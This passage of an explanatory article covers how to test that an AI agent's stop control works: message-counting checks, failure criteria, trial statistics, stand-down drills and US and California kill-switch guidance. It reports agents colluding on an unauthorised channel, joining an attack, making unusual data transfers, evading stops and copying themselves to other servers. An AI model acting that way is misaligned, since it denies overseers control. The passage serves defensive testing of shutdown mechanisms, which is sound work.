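The method may take an extra round to detect that activity has ended, but under its assumptions it never reports this too early. It doesn't stop the activity, so in the example the supplier in Lisbon got paid while the checker was counting.

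### What the count takes for granted

The method works only if the checker knows every participant. The script that copies bank details isn't in the table, so it could run all evening without changing a total. The bank isn't in the table either, so the count omits any payment instruction that the bank has received but not carried out. The manager has to ask the bank about it.

Unknown participants and channels are a real problem with capable agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* reports that, after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, investigators found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A count of messages and files on the approved channels would have missed all of them.

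The participants also have to report their message counts accurately. A faulty program may lose its counters in a restart, and an agent trying to avoid a stop has no reason to report its messages. Counting messages at a gateway that they all have to pass through is safer, for much the same reason that a fence has to sit outside the framework.

The check also depends on each message arriving exactly once. If a message is lost, the sent total stays above the received total and the checker never reports that the job is over, which is inconvenient but safe. A duplicate is worse, because it adds an extra one to the received total and can hide another message that is still on its way.

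Finally, in the model, an idle participant wakes up only when it receives a message. Agents often break this rule because timers can wake them too. A harness may be waiting a minute to retry a request, and a scheduler may be waiting until Monday at 09:00 to start a payment run. A developer can repair the count by treating each timer as a message that the program sends to itself when it sets the timer and receives when the timer fires or someone cancels it. The totals would then stay unequal all weekend, as they should, because the payment run is still pending.

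### A test for a stop control

All this is much easier to establish in a test than during an emergency, because the tester can replace the bank with a dummy, list every participant in advance and choose the exact moment of the stop. Joshi's tests use a scripted provider, a program that replaces the model service and returns prepared replies, so every trial reaches the same point in the same way.

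Before the first trial, the tester should write down what will count as a failure, as Khan did for *Stop Means Stop*. For an agent, three findings should count as failures:

- the harness sends the model a new request, or starts a tool, after accepting the stop;
- a process that the run started is still alive after the harness has reported "stopped";
- an effect lands after that report.

The tester then stops the agent in every phase of a turn, since a harness can handle a stop correctly in one phase but not in another.

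| When the stop arrives | What to look for afterwards |
|---|---|
| While the model is generating | A tool call from the discarded reply that runs anyway |
| After the first of three tool calls in a reply | The second or third call starting |
| While an approval request is open | A late "Allow" that still works |
| While a command is running | The command, or a process it started, surviving the stop |
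| Between a tool's result and the next request | The request going out |
| During the wait before a retry | The retry going out |
| While a helper is working | Another request or tool call from the helper |

*Numbering events.* Clocks on different computers disagree, and even a small difference can hide a failure. Suppose the harness's clock is 200 milliseconds ahead of the dummy bank's. The harness reports "stopped" at 15:10:00.000 on its clock, which is 15:09:59.800 on the bank's. If the bank then accepts a payment at 15:09:59.900 on its own clock, the payment came 100 milliseconds after the report, but the timestamps put it before. Instead, one program should receive notice of every event and number them as they arrive, and the harness and the dummy bank should each wait for their number before continuing. If the report is event 41 and the payment is event 42, the payment was late. If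 a single recorder isn't possible, the tester should treat the order of two events as undecided when their timestamps differ by less than the possible clock error.

After the stop, the tester needs to keep watching for longer than the longest permitted tool run, or the longest permitted wait before a retry if that is longer. With Joshi's 30-second command, a tester who watched for only ten seconds would have missed the late effect. If a tool has no time limit, no watch is long enough, which is a good reason to set one. Jim Sherlock, the security specialist quoted by IT Brew, also recommends credentials that expire after a set time so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Once a credential expires, the tester can stop watching for actions that need it. For jobs scheduled days ahead, the tester can list them or move the test computer's clock forward.

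A tester can check what the harness does after a stop. Joshi's test stops a reply midway, runs a second turn and checks the identifiers of the tool calls, because calls left open by the first turn can corrupt the second. Joshi also kills the harness after the second of three tool results and checks that the first two survive. Restarting the harness after a stop would also be sensible, to see whether the old work resumes.

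The tester also needs to check that the test works. In a control trial with no stop, every planned effect should appear in the log. Otherwise, an empty log after a stop may mean only that the logging is broken. The tester should also include a tool built to ignore the stop and confirm that the test reports a failure.

A test that replaces the model with scripted replies checks only the stop control. Testing whether an agent obeys a typed "stop" requires the real model and many more trials, because the model may respond differently each time.

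### What zero failures can prove

Joshi saw the 30-second command keep running after Ctrl-C in all three trials, which was enough to establish the fault, although three trials in which the command stopped would have been little evidence that there was no fault.

If each stop fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure.

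| Trials, all without a failure | Failure rate that remains plausible (95 percent bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | up to 63% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 120 | up to 2.5% |
| 300 | up to 1% |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% |

Whether a 1 percent failure rate is acceptable depends on how often the user stops the agent and what the agent is doing. The person whose logs Joshi counted stopped an agent 40 times in about three weeks. At that pace, a 1 percent rate means a failed stop every seven or eight weeks. That is tolerable for someone editing documents, but probably not for someone paying suppliers.

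The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose a harness has a fault that appears only when the stop arrives within a particular 5 milliseconds of a ten-second turn. A stop at a random moment has a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting that window, so 300 random trials would miss the fault about 86 percent of the time. Aiming the stop at the boundaries between phases is far more efficient than adding random trials. Varying the computer's speed may also help, because it shifts the timing.

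Repeating an identical scripted trial 300 times adds little evidence, because the trials are hardly independent. For a mechanism that should work every time, reading the code is often better evidence than counting successful trials. The interceptor passed all 120 of Munirathinam's trials, but a failure rate of up to 2.5 percent is still plausible, so its code is a better reason to trust it.

A passed test can also show less than it seems to. Joshi's central rule for stops is that no new tool or request follows one. The rule is tagged "Tested", which means only that no counterexample was found in the cases tried. The broader item on stopping still failed on Joshi's own 30-item checklist, as did 13 others. Any new version of the harness or its tools requires new tests, as does any new version of the model when stops are typed.

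### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that the agent has stopped all activity and can no longer access any system. According to the article, organisations should pass this drill before they give an agent access to their systems, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

In the drill, someone can test directly whether the agent has lost access by trying its credentials on each system and seeing whether the system refuses them. But showing that the agent is doing nothing requires the records, counts and observation time described above.

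The article also calls for drilling agents as a team. About 700 of the 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and tests of one agent at a time can miss what agents do together. Stop tests have the same limit, because each agent might pass alone even though a job that one sent to another keeps running after both have stopped.

Eurasia Review's article adds that people must be able to interrupt or contain the system within the time the mission requires. Another question in the article is whether staff can carry on essential work without the agent. This is easy to leave out of a drill, but a manager who can't pay wages without the agent will hesitate to stop it.

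According to Eurasia Review, after the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers from its test agents on 28 July 2026, it terminated the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Isolating the machines was sensible because a process that survived the termination could not have reached anything outside them.

### What governments ask for

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It calls for mechanisms to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity". It also calls for testing control measures before deployment, with both people and AI systems trying to defeat them, and for drills covering detection, response and recovery. These recommendations don't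 specify how many trials to run or what counts as a pass.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise operators, before restarting agents, to confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. Operators should also have a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. The agencies suggest placing canaries, which are decoys that raise an alarm when touched, to detect agents that have got outside their bounds. A canary can reveal an agent that nobody had listed, but only if the agent touches it.

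The guidance is mainly for developers, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that it can also apply to companies that deploy agents. The company with the payment agent could therefore use parts of the guidance, although it is not required to.

California is considering mandatory checks. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, gave a state agency until 16 November to study and recommend changes to the law. Among other options, the agency had to assess a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works. The order does not itself require a kill switch, though it is sometimes read that way. The agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving the verifying organisations.

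The report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that developers of large systems show they can shut down their models in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Independent bodies would periodically test the shutdown procedures, including whether a model can resist them or copy parts of itself to other servers, according to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. The report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers are hard to disable. A developer could therefore pass every test on its own equipment while copies elsewhere kept running.

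These tests would be only as reliable as the auditors who run them. Rif Saurous, who works for the auditing nonprofit METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess, CalMatters reports. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors to companies itself and revoke the licences of auditors that aren't independent enough.

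The recommendations aren't binding yet. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they need the legislature's approval and that the state currently has no power to order such a shutdown. Wiblin, whose commentary *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* supports the plan, confirms that it isn't law and says that legislators return on 7 December 2026.

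The federal AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to halt their most powerful systems, but IT Brew's summary of the bill mentions no duty to test that ability. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button". Both would be hard to enact. Wiblin expects that rules as strong as California's would have to survive a presidential veto, and he doubts that Congress has the votes.
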